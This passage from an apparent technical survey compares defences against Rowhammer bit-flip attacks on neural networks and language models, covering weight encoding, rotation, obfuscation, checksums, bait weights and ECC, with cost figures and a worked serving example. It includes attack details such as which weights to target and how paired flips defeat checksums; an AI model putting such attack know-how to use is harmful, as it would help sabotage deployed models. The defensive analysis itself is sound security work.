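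The decoded weights are ordinary integers, so a single bit flip can change one. Velčický and colleagues propose decoding once every 1,000 runs of the model to save time, so the program has to keep the decoded copy between decodings. If it keeps that copy in ordinary memory, an attacker can change a weight there, and the change will last until the next decoding. The attacker may therefore have more reason to target the decoded copy than the encoded one, unless decoding is frequent enough to replace the decoded copy before an attack can finish.

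### Why one flip can ruin a language model

DeepNcode makes it harder to change a weight, whichever weight it is. Liu and Chen started from the observation that some weights matter far more than others. A linear layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies each of them by a weight before adding up the results. If an attacker changes a weight by ΔW, the layer's output changes by

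Δy = x × ΔW

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. The same flip therefore does more damage when the activation is large.

Language models tend to have a few positions in the activation vector where values are consistently much larger than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, position 706 reached about 6, while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Flipping a bit in a weight that multiplies position 706 therefore disturbs the output about 30 times as much as the same flip in a weight for a neighbouring position.

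Liu and Chen traced three failures in which a single bit flip ruined a model. Each flip hit a weight attached to a position in the top 0.3% of its layer, ranked by largest activation. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, that position ranked first. The flip in Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 6 to 428,000.

### Rotating the activations and the weights

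Rotated Robustness spreads each large activation over many positions. It uses an orthogonal matrix, a square grid of numbers Q that rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length. Multiplying Q by its transpose Qᵀ (the same grid with rows and columns swapped) gives the identity matrix I, which leaves everything as it was. If X holds the activations and W the weights, the layer computes

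Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender computes QᵀW once, before deployment, and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, the system multiplies the activations by Q, and the two rotations cancel out. The output would be unchanged in exact arithmetic, but the defender has to round the rotated weights to 8 bits again, so it can differ slightly.

Here is an invented example with four activations, only one of which is large:

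| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Rotated activations | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Rotated weights | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

A rotation preserves the sum of the squares, so an activation of 6 spread evenly over four positions becomes 3 in each (6² = 4 × 3² = 36). Spread over 768 positions, the width of this layer in OPT-125M, it would become 6/√768, or about 0.22, in each, which is close to an ordinary activation.

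Suppose a flip changes a weight by 1.28, as in the 8-bit layer example at the start. If it hits the first of the original weights, the output changes by 7.68. After rotation over four positions, the output changes by 3.84, and over 768 positions by about 0.28. But a flip in any of the other three original weights would have had no effect, because their activations were zero, and after the rotation it does as much harm as a flip in the first. The method therefore removes the especially dangerous weights but makes all the others a little more dangerous.

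Mixing takes time, so the real version mixes some positions more than others. The defender first runs 128 passages of ordinary text through the model and records the largest activation at each position. The rotation then works in steps, each of which spreads an activation over twice as many positions and divides its size by √2. The most sensitive positions go through the most steps. Because each step pairs positions, the method splits widths that aren't a power of two into blocks. In OPT-125M, it spread the large activation over 512 positions rather than 768, which makes each share about 0.27.

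Mixing the sensitive positions most makes the defence much more effective. Liu and Chen compared this method with a version that did the same amount of mixing but assigned positions at random. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.3 with their method and 181,000 with the random assignment.

### What 100 flips did to eight models

Liu and Chen tested eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion weights. They used the search method from the 2019 attack, which repeatedly flips the bit that does the most damage. The simulated attacker could read the rotated weights and ran a fresh search against each defence, so the test was harder than the one for DeepNcode. They counted the flips needed to push perplexity above 100, up to a limit of 100 flips.

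The undefended models passed that threshold after 2 to 18 flips. For comparison, Liu and Chen tested QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to make rounding more accurate, not to defend against attacks.

| Model | Flips with QuaRot | Flips with Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five models with 1 to 14 billion weights | More than 100 | More than 100 |

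On the five larger models, the two rotations gave similar protection, so the special design mainly helped the smaller ones. Operators who already rotate larger models for other reasons may therefore already have similar protection.

The tests stopped at 100 flips, so the larger models' breaking point is unknown. The physical attacks described earlier have already made several hundred flips, though not at freely chosen positions. The threshold also hides earlier damage. With the defence in place, OPT-125M's perplexity rose from its normal level of about 25 to 42 after 30 flips and 65 after 50. Qwen2.5-7B held up much better, scoring 71.5% on a selection of exam questions and 84% on a test of everyday physical reasoning after 100 flips, both close to its normal scores.

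All these attacks were untargeted. An attacker who wants to plant one false answer doesn't need to raise perplexity, and Liu and Chen didn't test whether rotation makes such a targeted attack harder.

They also ran random-flip trials on four of the models, flipping each stored bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, which came to between 860,000 and 15.7 million flips per trial. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the threshold in 34 of 1,000 trials and each of the other three in only one or two. With Rotated Robustness, none of the four did. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, but for the others the drop from one or two failures to none could easily be luck, since 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The change in the worst results is more convincing, as Llama-2-7B's highest perplexity in any trial fell from 934 to 6.4.

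### Recreating a one-bit failure

Liu and Chen also counted the bits that an attacker with full knowledge of the rotation would have to change to recreate the three one-flip failures exactly. A change to one original weight corresponds to small changes in hundreds or thousands of rotated weights, so the attacker had to change 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. With QuaRot, the attacker had to change even more bits in all three cases.

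Far fewer flips can cause comparable damage. The search in the main test pushed OPT-125M past the threshold with 79 flips. When the positions were mixed somewhat less, 75 flips raised its perplexity to about 4,480, which is worse than the recreated failure.

If rotation spreads an activation over 768 positions, a flipped weight causes about 1/28 of the error it would have caused before, because √768 is about 28. Matching the original error would then take about 28 flips that all push the same output in the same direction, or 64 at a width of 4,096. This rough estimate assumes that a flip changes a rotated weight as much as an original one, which may not be true, since rotation tends to even out the weights and can shrink the largest.

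The search found no such set within 100 flips on the five larger models. These models may need more than 100 flips. The search may also have missed a smaller set, because it picks each flip for its immediate effect and may overlook flips that do harm only in combination. Liu and Chen don't claim that their figures are minimums.

### Moving the vulnerable bits

An attacker who has searched a published model knows that, say, the 5,000th weight in the file is a good target. ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, puts a different weight in that place by inserting parts that take up memory but don't change the model's answer.

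Some of these parts are dummy neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with three weights each, stored as a, b, c, d, e, f, and d is the attacker's target in fourth place. The defender inserts a neuron with three zero weights between them:

a, b, c, 0, 0, 0, d, e, f

Now d is in seventh place, and a flip in fourth place hits a zero. The dummy neuron always outputs zero, and the next layer multiplies that output by an extra weight, also set to zero, so the model's answers stay the same. A single flip in a dummy neuron is also harmless, because if it makes either the output or the extra weight nonzero, the other is still zero and so is their product.

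The defender can also insert a whole dummy layer, an identity matrix that passes every number on unchanged. The network then applies its activation function a second time. This changes nothing with the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because the first pass has already removed them. It would change the numbers with some of the smoother functions that language models use. The version for language models inserts only dummy neurons. A flip in a dummy layer can also do more damage than one in a dummy neuron, because each 1 in the identity matrix carries a whole stream of numbers that the flip could distort.

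The program finds the weights with the largest effect on the model's error, puts a random number of dummy parts in front of each, and inserts others elsewhere in the model with a lower probability. It then searches the new version for vulnerable positions. If any of them matches a vulnerable position in the old version, the program starts again with another random pattern. ObfusBFA applies the same idea to program code.

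### What has to stay secret

ObfusBFA doesn't raise the number of flips needed by an attacker who can read the rearranged model. On the image classifier ResNet-32, a targeted attack from *T-BFA* took 3 flips before the defence. Such an attacker could rerun the search on the rearranged model and would probably need about 3 flips again. DeepNcode and Rotated Robustness keep whatever protection they give even if the attacker has read every stored bit.

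Yan and colleagues compare ObfusBFA to encryption, where everyone may know the algorithm as long as the key is secret. The attacker may know the original model and how ObfusBFA works, but not the random pattern or the rearranged copy. The comparison is fair about what must stay secret, but not about how well the method hides it, because an encryption key has a known number of possibilities and Yan and colleagues don't calculate how many patterns an attacker would have to try. They say a theoretical bound is beyond the scope of current work. The weights' positions also depend on each other. Two neighbouring weights with no dummy between them move by the same amount, so an attacker who finds one has found both.

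Memory contents can also leak. The Rowhammer attack from which Velčický and colleagues take their flipping rate recovered secret encryption keys. Yan and colleagues tried to recover the positions of weight bits from a model's electronic side effects and got only 0.7% right, which is reassuring, but only about that method.

The defender can limit the damage from a leak by regularly generating a new pattern and starting a fresh copy of the model with it, which makes anything the attacker has learned about the old positions useless. Yan and colleagues suggest doing this every 10 minutes because, they say, flipping the bits can take hours. Elsewhere they say it takes dozens of seconds, which fits the DeepHammer results. At that speed, an attacker who learned the pattern within the first few minutes would have plenty of time to flip the bits before the next renewal. Generating a new pattern takes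 less than a second, so the defender could renew it much more often.

### How well hiding works

In the main tests, Yan and colleagues found the most damaging bits in the original model and flipped the same positions in the rearranged one. Ten flips cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.8% to 0.1%, but had no effect on the defended model. These are some of the results for targeted attacks:

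| Attack | Model | Bits flipped | Success without defence | Success with ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | ResNet-32 | 3 | 99.7% | 21.4% |
| TBT | ResNet-32 | 147 | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| TA-LBF | ResNet-32 | 11 on average | 100% | 1.9% |
| OneFlip | ResNet-32 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| BitHydra (endless answers) | Llama-2-7B | 30 | 97.1% | 0% |

The results confirm that flips at outdated positions do little harm, as expected from the earlier experiments with random flips, but don't measure how hard it is to find the new positions.

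The defended ResNet-50 still lost more than six percentage points of accuracy when the number of flips rose to 156. One possible reason is that the dummies shift the stored weights by whole weight positions, so a flip aimed at the most significant bit of one weight lands on the most significant bit of another. Such flips should do more harm than truly random ones, most of which hit less significant bits.

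Yan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and flips extra bits up to 11 places either side of each old position. The attacks hardly became more successful, except for T-BFA on ResNet-34, whose success rate rose from 10.4% to 22.9%. But the test is too easy for the defence. In an image classifier layer with 16 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, a single dummy neuron adds 144 weights, so every weight after it moves by at least 144 places. An attacker who searches 11 places either side will almost never find the target. A stronger test would let the attacker work out which shifts are likely and try those.

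### Shuffling channels instead

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposed hiding weights without adding anything to the model. Each layer of an image classifier produces a set of channels, which the next layer combines by adding. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the defender can shuffle one layer's channels as long as they reorder the next layer's weights to match.

Shuffling a layer's channels hides the positions of its weights, which works best against attacks that need many exact flips and least well against attacks such as OneFlip, which need only one. A layer with n channels has n! possible orders, or about 21 trillion for 16 channels, but an attacker who needs one particular weight doesn't have to guess the whole order. If the defender has shuffled 16 input channels and 16 output channels, that weight can be in 16 × 16 = 256 places, so a blind guess has a 1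 in 256 chance of hitting it. For two weights that share no channel, the odds fall to 1 in 57,600.

Gongye and colleagues rely on speed more than secrecy. They assume the attacker can find the vulnerable bits immediately after each shuffle but then needs dozens of seconds to move the right memory pages into place. Shuffling the model every second leaves too little time for that.

Their shuffling moves the weights around in memory without replacing them, so the attacker's flips stay in the model and add up. Average accuracy stayed high in their tests, but a misplaced flip occasionally hit an important weight, and the worst cases were much worse than the average. They therefore added a monitor that regularly runs one of 20 reference images through the model, compares the outputs with those of the clean model, and reloads the weights from disk if the average difference becomes too large.

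Like other checks on accuracy, the monitor can miss a targeted attack. The shuffling also leaves targeted attackers some useful information, because it keeps the last layer's outputs in their original order. An attacker who wants more pictures classified as "cat" still knows which row of weights to change, though not which input each weight in that row belongs to. Gongye and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how much this helps the attacker.

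## What do defences cost in delay, memory and accuracy?

HammerDodger reshuffles a model's weights every second, which adds computation for as long as the model runs. An operator who rotates the weights does much of the computation before deployment, but still has to rotate the activations for every answer. An hour of preparation hardly matters for a model that answers a million questions a day, but 5% more processing time per answer means buying about 5% more processors.

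Rotated Robustness and DeepNcode need only light, one-time preparation. Aegis takes much more work because its exits need training. With ObfusBFA, the operator repeats the preparation for every new pattern. Yan and colleagues keep this preparation short for OpenBLAS, a common mathematical library, by recompiling only eight of its source files, which takes about 0.8 seconds in total.

The table shows the overhead that remains while the model runs. Wang and colleagues, Velčický and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Liu and Chen each measured their own defence.

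| Defence | Models and hardware | Running time | Storage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (2023) | ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on two small computers, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4 | 46–59% of the original, on average | ResNet-32: from 1.9 to 6.1 MB; VGG-16: from 58.3 to 65.6 MB | 0.3–2.0 points lower |
| DeepNcode (2024) | Small image classifiers on an Intel Core i5 desktop processor | +37% if decoding at every run, +0.04% at every 1,000th | +50–75% for 8-bit weights, +75–125% for 4-bit | Unchanged |
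| ObfusBFA, weights (2025) | ResNet-20 on an AMD server processor | +6.6% | Rises with the number of dummies | Within 0.02 points |
| ObfusBFA, program code (2025) | ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same processor | From −13% to +5% | Up to +0.4% for the library, up to +10.7% for compiled models | Unchanged |
| Rotated Robustness (2026) | Four language models on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor | +5.2–14.1% to read the prompt, +0.5–9.8% per generated token | +0.097–0.584% | Small change from rounding |

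All of these defences preserve accuracy much better than binarisation, which lowered one model's accuracy by 11 points. The random draw in Aegis doesn't seem to hurt accuracy, since it lost slightly less accuracy than fixed exits in all eight cases Wang and colleagues tested.

### When the average hides the longest wait

Aegis is the only defence in the table that clearly saves time, because most pictures leave the network early. The saving depends on how hard the picture is. In the earlier example, the system drew three of the network's eight exits at random. If every exit is confident about a picture, the shallowest of the three classifies it, on average just after the second of the eight. If none is confident, the deepest of the three classifies it. In 37.5% of draws that is the original last layer, and the picture takes longer than it would without the defence because it passes through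 two added classifiers as well as the whole network.

An operator with a fixed deadline must plan for that longest path. A camera that must recognise an obstacle within 50 milliseconds needs a processor fast enough for the whole network plus the extra classifiers, even if the average picture takes half as long. Aegis would save such a system energy but wouldn't let it use a slower processor.

Early exits also save less time when a server processes many pictures together, because the batch isn't finished until its slowest picture is. The picture of a dog in the earlier example reached the last layer in 6 of 56 draws, or about 11% of the time. If every picture behaved like that one, the chance of at least one reaching the last layer would be 60% in a batch of 8 and 97% in a batch of 32. The server could return finished answers early and continue with a smaller batch, but graphics processors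 often take nearly as long to process a half-empty batch as a full one.

Drawing the same exits for the whole batch would save time, since 62.5% of draws leave out the last layer. But an attacker who submitted several pictures together would then face one draw instead of several. The average saving of 46–59% on two small devices is therefore weak evidence of how much time a busy server would save.

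Velčický and colleagues report that a 4-bit ResNet-20 takes 0.83 milliseconds to classify a picture and that DeepNcode's decoding takes 0.31 milliseconds. Decoding once every 1,000 runs makes the average delay negligible, but one picture in every 1,000 still takes 37% longer to classify.

Decoding time grows with the number of weights. The test processor decoded an 8-bit ResNet-18 in 13.5 milliseconds, or roughly 1.2 nanoseconds per weight. At that rate, a language model with 8 billion weights would take more than nine seconds to decode. A graphics processor could probably decode much faster, but the published tests cover only small image classifiers.

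### What the storage figures leave out

The 50% figure for DeepNcode counts only the weights encoded with the 12-bit code. The encoded weights and the decoded copy that the program keeps between decodings together take 2.5 times the original space. The program could decode one layer at a time and discard the decoded copy after use, but it would then have to decode at every run and incur the 37% overhead each time.

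ObfusBFA can also need more memory than its dummies take up. Yan and colleagues suggest running several copies of the model and updating them in turn, so that changing the pattern doesn't interrupt the service. An operator who would otherwise run one copy then needs enough memory for at least two.

A large percentage increase in memory can also be small in absolute terms. Aegis more than triples the size of ResNet-32, but this adds only 4.2 MB, and Wang and colleagues point out that even small devices usually have gigabytes of memory. VGG-16 grows by only 13% but gains more memory, 7.3 MB. For a large language model, a 50% increase takes up several more gigabytes on an expensive graphics processor.

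Rotated Robustness needs little storage because it stores six bytes for each input position in a layer instead of the full rotation matrix. Those bytes record the position's rank, its sign and how many mixing steps it goes through. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 4 MiB of weights and needs 12 KiB of these records, about 0.3% of the size of the weights. This percentage falls as layers get wider, which is why the largest of the four models had the smallest overhead.

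Its delay is harder to predict. Liu and Chen calculate that rotating the activations for such a layer adds only 0.56% to the arithmetic, yet the four models took 5.2% to 14.1% longer to read a prompt. Much of the extra time probably goes into moving numbers in memory and starting additional small programs on the graphics processor. Counting arithmetic operations can therefore greatly understate the delay a defence causes.

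Rounding the rotated weights seems to reduce accuracy very little. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 without the defence and 5.20 with the defence and 30 damaging flips, so the rotation alone can hardly have made much difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 6.13 and 6.25.

### Spending time on detection instead

None of the delays so far buys a warning. An operator can instead spend the time on integrity checking.

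The simplest record to check the weights against is their sum. Suppose a group of four weights contains 5, −3, 12 and 7, which add to 21. If an attacker flips the sign bit of the 5, it becomes −123 and the sum falls to −107, which no longer matches the record. *RADAR* (2021) describes a check of this kind that stores only two bits per group. With 512 weights in a group, the record takes 0.049% as much memory as the weights.

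An attacker can easily get past a plain sum by choosing flips that cancel out. If the attacker also flips the sign bit of the −3, it becomes 125 and the sum returns to 21. RADAR makes this harder by masking the weights before adding them and by forming each group from weights in scattered positions, but an attacker who knows these settings can still find flips that cancel out. In Liu and Chen's tests, an attacker with this knowledge could recreate each of the three failures that one flip had caused in an undefended model, using two flips that left the checksum unchanged.

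Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash instead, designed so that different weights rarely give the same value. To save time, they check only the layers that their analysis finds most vulnerable. Velčický and colleagues cite these results for ResNet-18:

| Method | Attacks detected | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 96.1% | Under 1% | 5.6 KB |
| HASHTAG | 100% | 0.01% | 1.8 KB |

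These costs are much smaller than those of hardening, but HASHTAG's figure depends on attackers targeting the layers it checks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, searched for damaging bits in a ResNet-20 three times, using different sample images each time. No layer received a flip in all three searches. A defender who checks only a few layers could therefore miss an attack, especially if the attacker knows which ones.

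### Bait for the attacker

NeuroPots tries to steer bit flips to locations the defender has chosen in advance. The defender enlarges the activations of a few neurons, so a search for the most damaging bits tends to choose the weights that multiply those activations. Rotated Robustness, by contrast, tries to remove weak points of this kind.

The system then checks only the bait, which makes up about 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34, and restores any altered weights from a clean copy. On ImageNet, this added 0.69 milliseconds (about 5%) to a 14-millisecond run and 99 KB (about 0.5%) to a 22 MB model. The defender can plant the bait either without retraining, using a few test images, or with a few rounds of fine-tuning.

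Liu and colleagues report that the check misses almost no attacks, but it is less useful against an attacker who knows exactly where the bait is. They don't try to restore accuracy after such an attack, because the attacker could avoid the bait completely. Bait may also affect the network's answers when it isn't under attack. For NeuroPots, Yan and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of 1 to 1.4 points, 9.7% more running time on ResNet-20 and a 93.3% success rate in mitigating attacks.

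### Checking the answers

*DeepDyve* (2020) checks the model's answers rather than its weights. A much smaller network, the checker, classifies the same input, and a disagreement suggests a fault. This should also expose some backdoors as soon as someone uses the trigger, provided the attacker hasn't altered the checker too. Yan and colleagues put the extra computation at 9.1% on CIFAR-10.

A small checker network sometimes disagrees with the main network even when the main network is working properly. If the two disagree on 5% of ordinary pictures, an operator who classifies 100,000 pictures a day gets 5,000 false alarms. The defender can ignore disagreements between classes that the checker often confuses, such as cats and dogs. This removes many false alarms, but an attack that makes the main network mistake cats for dogs would then go unnoticed. A larger checker would agree with the main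 network more often but take longer to run.

### Why the record has to be out of reach

A defence that checks weights against a stored record must also protect that record. If the record is in ordinary memory, an attacker can change a weight and then alter the record to match. Velčický and colleagues note that one additional flip in the stored checksum is enough to defeat RADAR, so RADAR needs secure memory on the processor chip. Liu and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can't reach the checksums or the clean copies of the bait, for example because they are in a protected area of the processor. The program that makes the comparison also needs protection, because an attacker who disables it can change weights undetected.

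Protected memory is usually small, so the size of the record matters. The record for ResNet-18 takes a few kilobytes, which fit easily. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would take about 3 MB, which is still modest. Repairing the model takes more memory, because a checksum reveals that a group of weights has changed but not what the weights were. Restoring them requires a clean copy, and a full copy is as large as the model. NeuroPots reduces the memory needed by storing copies of the bait alone.

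RADAR's repair method needs no copy of the weights because it disables the affected group. This can work well after a few flips but fails badly after many. In Liu and Chen's random-flip trials, each group of 512 weights received 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR disabled a large part of the model. Perplexity passed 100 in all 1,000 trials on each of four language models, whereas the worst undefended model failed in 3.4% of trials. Liu and Chen note that this reflects unusually dense damage, not how well RADAR detects attacks.

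### One defence, two very different delays

The delay RADAR adds also shows why figures from different papers can't be ranked directly. In its original tests, RADAR added less than 1% to running time. When Liu and Chen ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, it added 4.4% to the time to process a prompt and 123% to the time to generate each token.

Both results can be right. The original figure comes from a simulated Arm processor running image classifiers, while Liu and Chen wrote their own version for language models on an H200. A language model reads a prompt of 2,048 tokens all at once, so it loads each weight and uses it thousands of times, and checking the weights adds little time. It then generates the answer one token at a time, loading all its weights again for each one. Loading takes up most of that time, so a check that reads every weight once more can roughly double the time per token.

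Liu and Chen warn against treating their figures, including those for FaR, as a reproduction of the original results. FaR is a training-free defence that reroutes a model's most vulnerable connections. In Liu and Chen's tests it added between 51% and 221% to the time per token, but its developers had said that it still needed optimising for models with billions of weights.

Yan and colleagues list extra running times of 0.8% for HammerDodger, 2.5% for DeepShuffle (which also shuffles channels), 6.6% for ObfusBFA and 9.7% for NeuroPots. They measured only the ObfusBFA figure and took the others from the original papers, partly because some of the code wasn't available. Differences of a few percentage points could therefore come from the processor, the number of images per batch or the speed of the undefended program, rather than from the defences.

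Even measurements on one machine can vary by that much. When Yan and colleagues inserted do-nothing instructions into a mathematical library, one model ran 13% faster and another 5% slower. They suggest the added instructions sometimes happen to align the code better for the processor. They averaged over only ten runs, so part of the difference could be noise.

### Choosing a defence for a chat service

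An operator can avoid some of these problems by comparing defences that one team has measured on the same machine. Suppose a company runs Qwen2.5-7B on an H200 and handles eight requests at a time, each with a prompt of 2,048 tokens and an answer of 200. The weights that need protection take up about 6.1 GB. The company sets these limits:

- The first word must appear within 1 second, and the full answer within 9 seconds.
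- The defence may take up no more than 300 MB of extra memory.
- The model may lose no more than one percentage point on a test of exam questions.

The table applies the overheads measured by Liu and Chen to this service. It assumes every token takes the same amount of time, although tokens late in an answer would take slightly longer.

| Defence | Wait for first word | Full answer | Extra memory | Within the time and memory limits? |
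|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 8.1 s | None | Yes |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.97 s | 8.5 s | 6.5 MB | Yes |
| QuaRot | 1.12 s | 8.7 s | 1 MB | No, first word too late |
| RADAR, checking at every token | 0.95 s | 16.9 s | 3 MB | No, answer too slow |
| FaR | 4.87 s | 20.4 s | 87 MB | No, too slow on both counts |

DeepNcode would need about 3 GB more for the encoded weights alone, so it exceeds the memory limit. Aegis also exceeds it, because a single extra exit with its own output layer would take about 500 MB at 8 bits per weight. ObfusBFA might fit if the company accepts a short interruption each time the pattern changes. A delay of 6.6% would be acceptable, but that figure comes from a small image classifier on a different processor, so the company would have to measure the delay on its own system.

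RADAR fails only because it checks the weights at every token, far more often than necessary. Each check adds about 44 milliseconds. If the company checked once while reading the prompt and then after every 20 tokens, the full answer would take about 8.5 seconds, with less than a second between checks. Even the fastest attacks described earlier needed more than a second per flip, so the system would usually catch an attack within a flip or two. The company would still need protected memory for the record, and an attacker who knew the settings could try to make flips that cancel out between two checks.

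The accuracy limit is harder to apply. Liu and Chen used 400 exam questions, which leaves an uncertainty of about four points either way, too much to tell whether a defence lowers accuracy by less than one point. The small change in perplexity suggests that Rotated Robustness would meet the limit, but the company would need to run several thousand questions on its own model to be reasonably sure.

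The choice also depends on the limits. If the company could wait 1.2 seconds for the first word, QuaRot would meet the time and memory limits too.

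## What does platform independence require, and which defences have it?

Unlike the company in the last example, a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download doesn't know which processor it will run on, because the same weights may end up on a rented server, a desktop computer or a camera. Wang and colleagues wanted a defence that works on all these devices, so they built Aegis into the model and required nothing special from the machine.

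A running model depends on several layers of hardware and software. Memory chips hold the weights, and a processor reads them. The operating system controls which program may use which part of memory. A deep-learning library such as PyTorch carries out the calculations, and a compiler may have turned the model into machine code beforehand. A defence that needs a particular feature from one of these layers either won't run on machines that lack it or will run there without protecting the model, which is harder to notice.

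### Memory chips and processors

Targeted row refresh and error-correcting memory (ECC) cover everything in memory, including weights, program code and page tables. With targeted row refresh, the memory chip monitors for rows that programs access unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It is common in DDR4 and DDR5 memory and requires nothing from the operator. But the operator can't repair it, and researchers have found access patterns that get past it in both generations. The industry has since agreed on stronger schemes, including one that counts the accesses to every row. In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported no known commercial system that used them.

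Whether an operator has ECC depends on the hardware. The table combines what Wang and colleagues and the *GPUHammer* researchers report about NVIDIA products.

| Hardware | ECC |
|---|---|
| Jetson Nano and Jetson AGX Xavier, small computers for devices | Missing |
| RTX A6000 and similar cards with GDDR6 memory | Available, but off by default |
| A100, H100, B100 and RTX 5090 | Built into the memory chips and on by default |

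The A6000 keeps the extra bits for ECC in a separate region of its ordinary memory. This region takes up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. In the *GPUHammer* tests, turning ECC on slowed memory access by up to 12% and machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. A language model that spends most of its time loading weights could slow down by close to 10%.

These delays are similar to those of Rotated Robustness, though the measurements come from different processors. For roughly the same delay, ECC protects everything on the card, while Rotated Robustness protects only the 8-bit weights. So an operator who can turn on ECC should usually do that first.

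Some operators can't turn on ECC. A cloud provider may not offer the option, and a device maker can't add ECC to a board that lacks it. Even with ECC on, a rare error of several bits can get through, as Lin and colleagues showed. ECC on a graphics card also doesn't protect the computer's main memory, which holds much of the software that controls the card.

### Operating systems and trusted hardware

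A Rowhammer attacker needs access to memory close to the victim's data, so system software can defend against the attack by keeping the two apart. Yan and colleagues describe two such schemes for main memory. ZebRAM surrounds each row of data with guard rows that absorb the flips, and Siloz keeps different virtual machines in separate regions of the memory chips. *GPUHammer* suggests that similar schemes could protect graphics cards, but NVIDIA would have to support them in its driver.

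NVIDIA offers two ways to separate customers. One divides a GPU's memory so that no two customers share a memory bank. The other, Confidential Computing, assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single customer's virtual machine. Both block the attack in *GPUHammer*, which needs the attacker's and the victim's data to be in the same bank.

Confidential Computing is a kind of trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program from the rest of the system. Some integrity checks, such as NeuroPots, also need one for their records. A cheap camera may not have one, and a customer who rents a small share of a graphics card may not want to pay for the whole card.

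All these protections need the cooperation of whoever controls the machine. A developer can't include them in a model that people download.

### Libraries and compilers

Defences built into the model avoid these obstacles but depend more on the software that runs the model. Some integrity checks need new code for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors, and won't run on another maker's processors until someone rewrites that code.

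Aegis needs only ordinary network layers and a source of random numbers. Wang and colleagues ran it on a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, so there is good evidence that it doesn't depend on particular hardware. It does depend on how the model is run. PyTorch normally runs a model step by step, so the program can choose a different exit for each picture. Compilers such as TVM and Glow instead turn the model into a standalone program beforehand, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* that these compilers don't support random exits. An operator who compiles models for speed, or to fit them on a small device, therefore can't use Aegis in its published form.

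A defender might avoid this obstacle by compiling the layers between each pair of exits separately and having an ordinary program choose the exits at random and call the compiled pieces. PyTorch's compiler can already split a model at a step it can't compile. But splitting loses some of the speed gained by compiling, and the program that chooses the exits becomes a new target. If a bit flip stopped the choice from being random, the operator would be left with fixed exits, which gave little protection against attackers who knew about them.

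Rotated Robustness should be easier to compile because it performs the same arithmetic for every input. However, the program that runs the model has to rotate the activations before each protected layer. An unmodified program would load the rotated weights and produce nonsense, so a developer publishing a protected model needs a modified version of every program people might use to run it. Liu and Chen measured the delay on one processor, the H200. It could be quite different on a phone or an older card, where moving data in memory takes a different share of the time.

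DeepNcode requires less of the library, which can run the model unchanged once the system has translated the codewords back into ordinary integers. Any processor can do the translation, but the protection depends on where the decoding routine is stored. Velčický and colleagues assume that it is in flash memory, where Rowhammer can't flip its bits. That is reasonable for a small controller that runs its program directly from flash. DeepNcode would also run on a desktop computer or server, but these machines copy programs into main memory before running them, so an attacker could flip bits in the decoder.

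### Flips in the program

An attacker who flips bits in the program doesn't need to change the weights. Chen and colleagues attacked 16 models compiled from three network designs with TVM and Glow. Using Rowhammer on DDR4 memory, they needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a model to guessing, and 71% of the attacks took a single flip. They cite averages of 12 to 24 flips for attacks on weights.

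Quantised models were no harder to attack this way. The attacker needed to know the network's design but not its weights, so keeping the weights secret wouldn't have helped. Most tests used x86 processors, though early results suggested that programs for Arm processors have similar weaknesses.

The FrameFlip attack, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, also needs only one flip and works regardless of the model. It targets a shared mathematical library such as OpenBLAS. When Yan and colleagues repeated the attack on a ResNet-20, accuracy fell from 97% to an average of between 34% and 37% across the vulnerable bits they had found.

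Language models face a newer version of the problem. Many services compile parts of a model while it is running, and vLLM, a widely used serving program, does this by default. The graphics processor does the calculations, but code in the computer's main memory chooses which compiled piece to use and sends the work to the processor. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that developed Aegis, flipped single bits in this code.

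In tests on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights, some bit flips made the models produce gibberish. Others left every word of the answer correct but made it take 97 to 125 times as long, so a request that normally took about a second took between 76 and 107 seconds. An operator who checked only the answers would notice nothing wrong. The attacker needed to know the version of the serving software but nothing about the model.

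The physical test used one desktop computer with DDR4 memory and no ECC. The researchers observed only 137 flips while searching its memory for weak cells, compared with about 600,000 on the DDR3 module that Yao and colleagues attacked. Those 137 were enough because each attack needed just one suitable flip. Having few weak cells in memory is therefore a much smaller obstacle to this attack than to one that needs 50 chosen flips.

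*JITterFlip* also tried the attack on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two defences for weights, FaR and LM-Fix. LM-Fix finds and repairs altered weights while the model runs.

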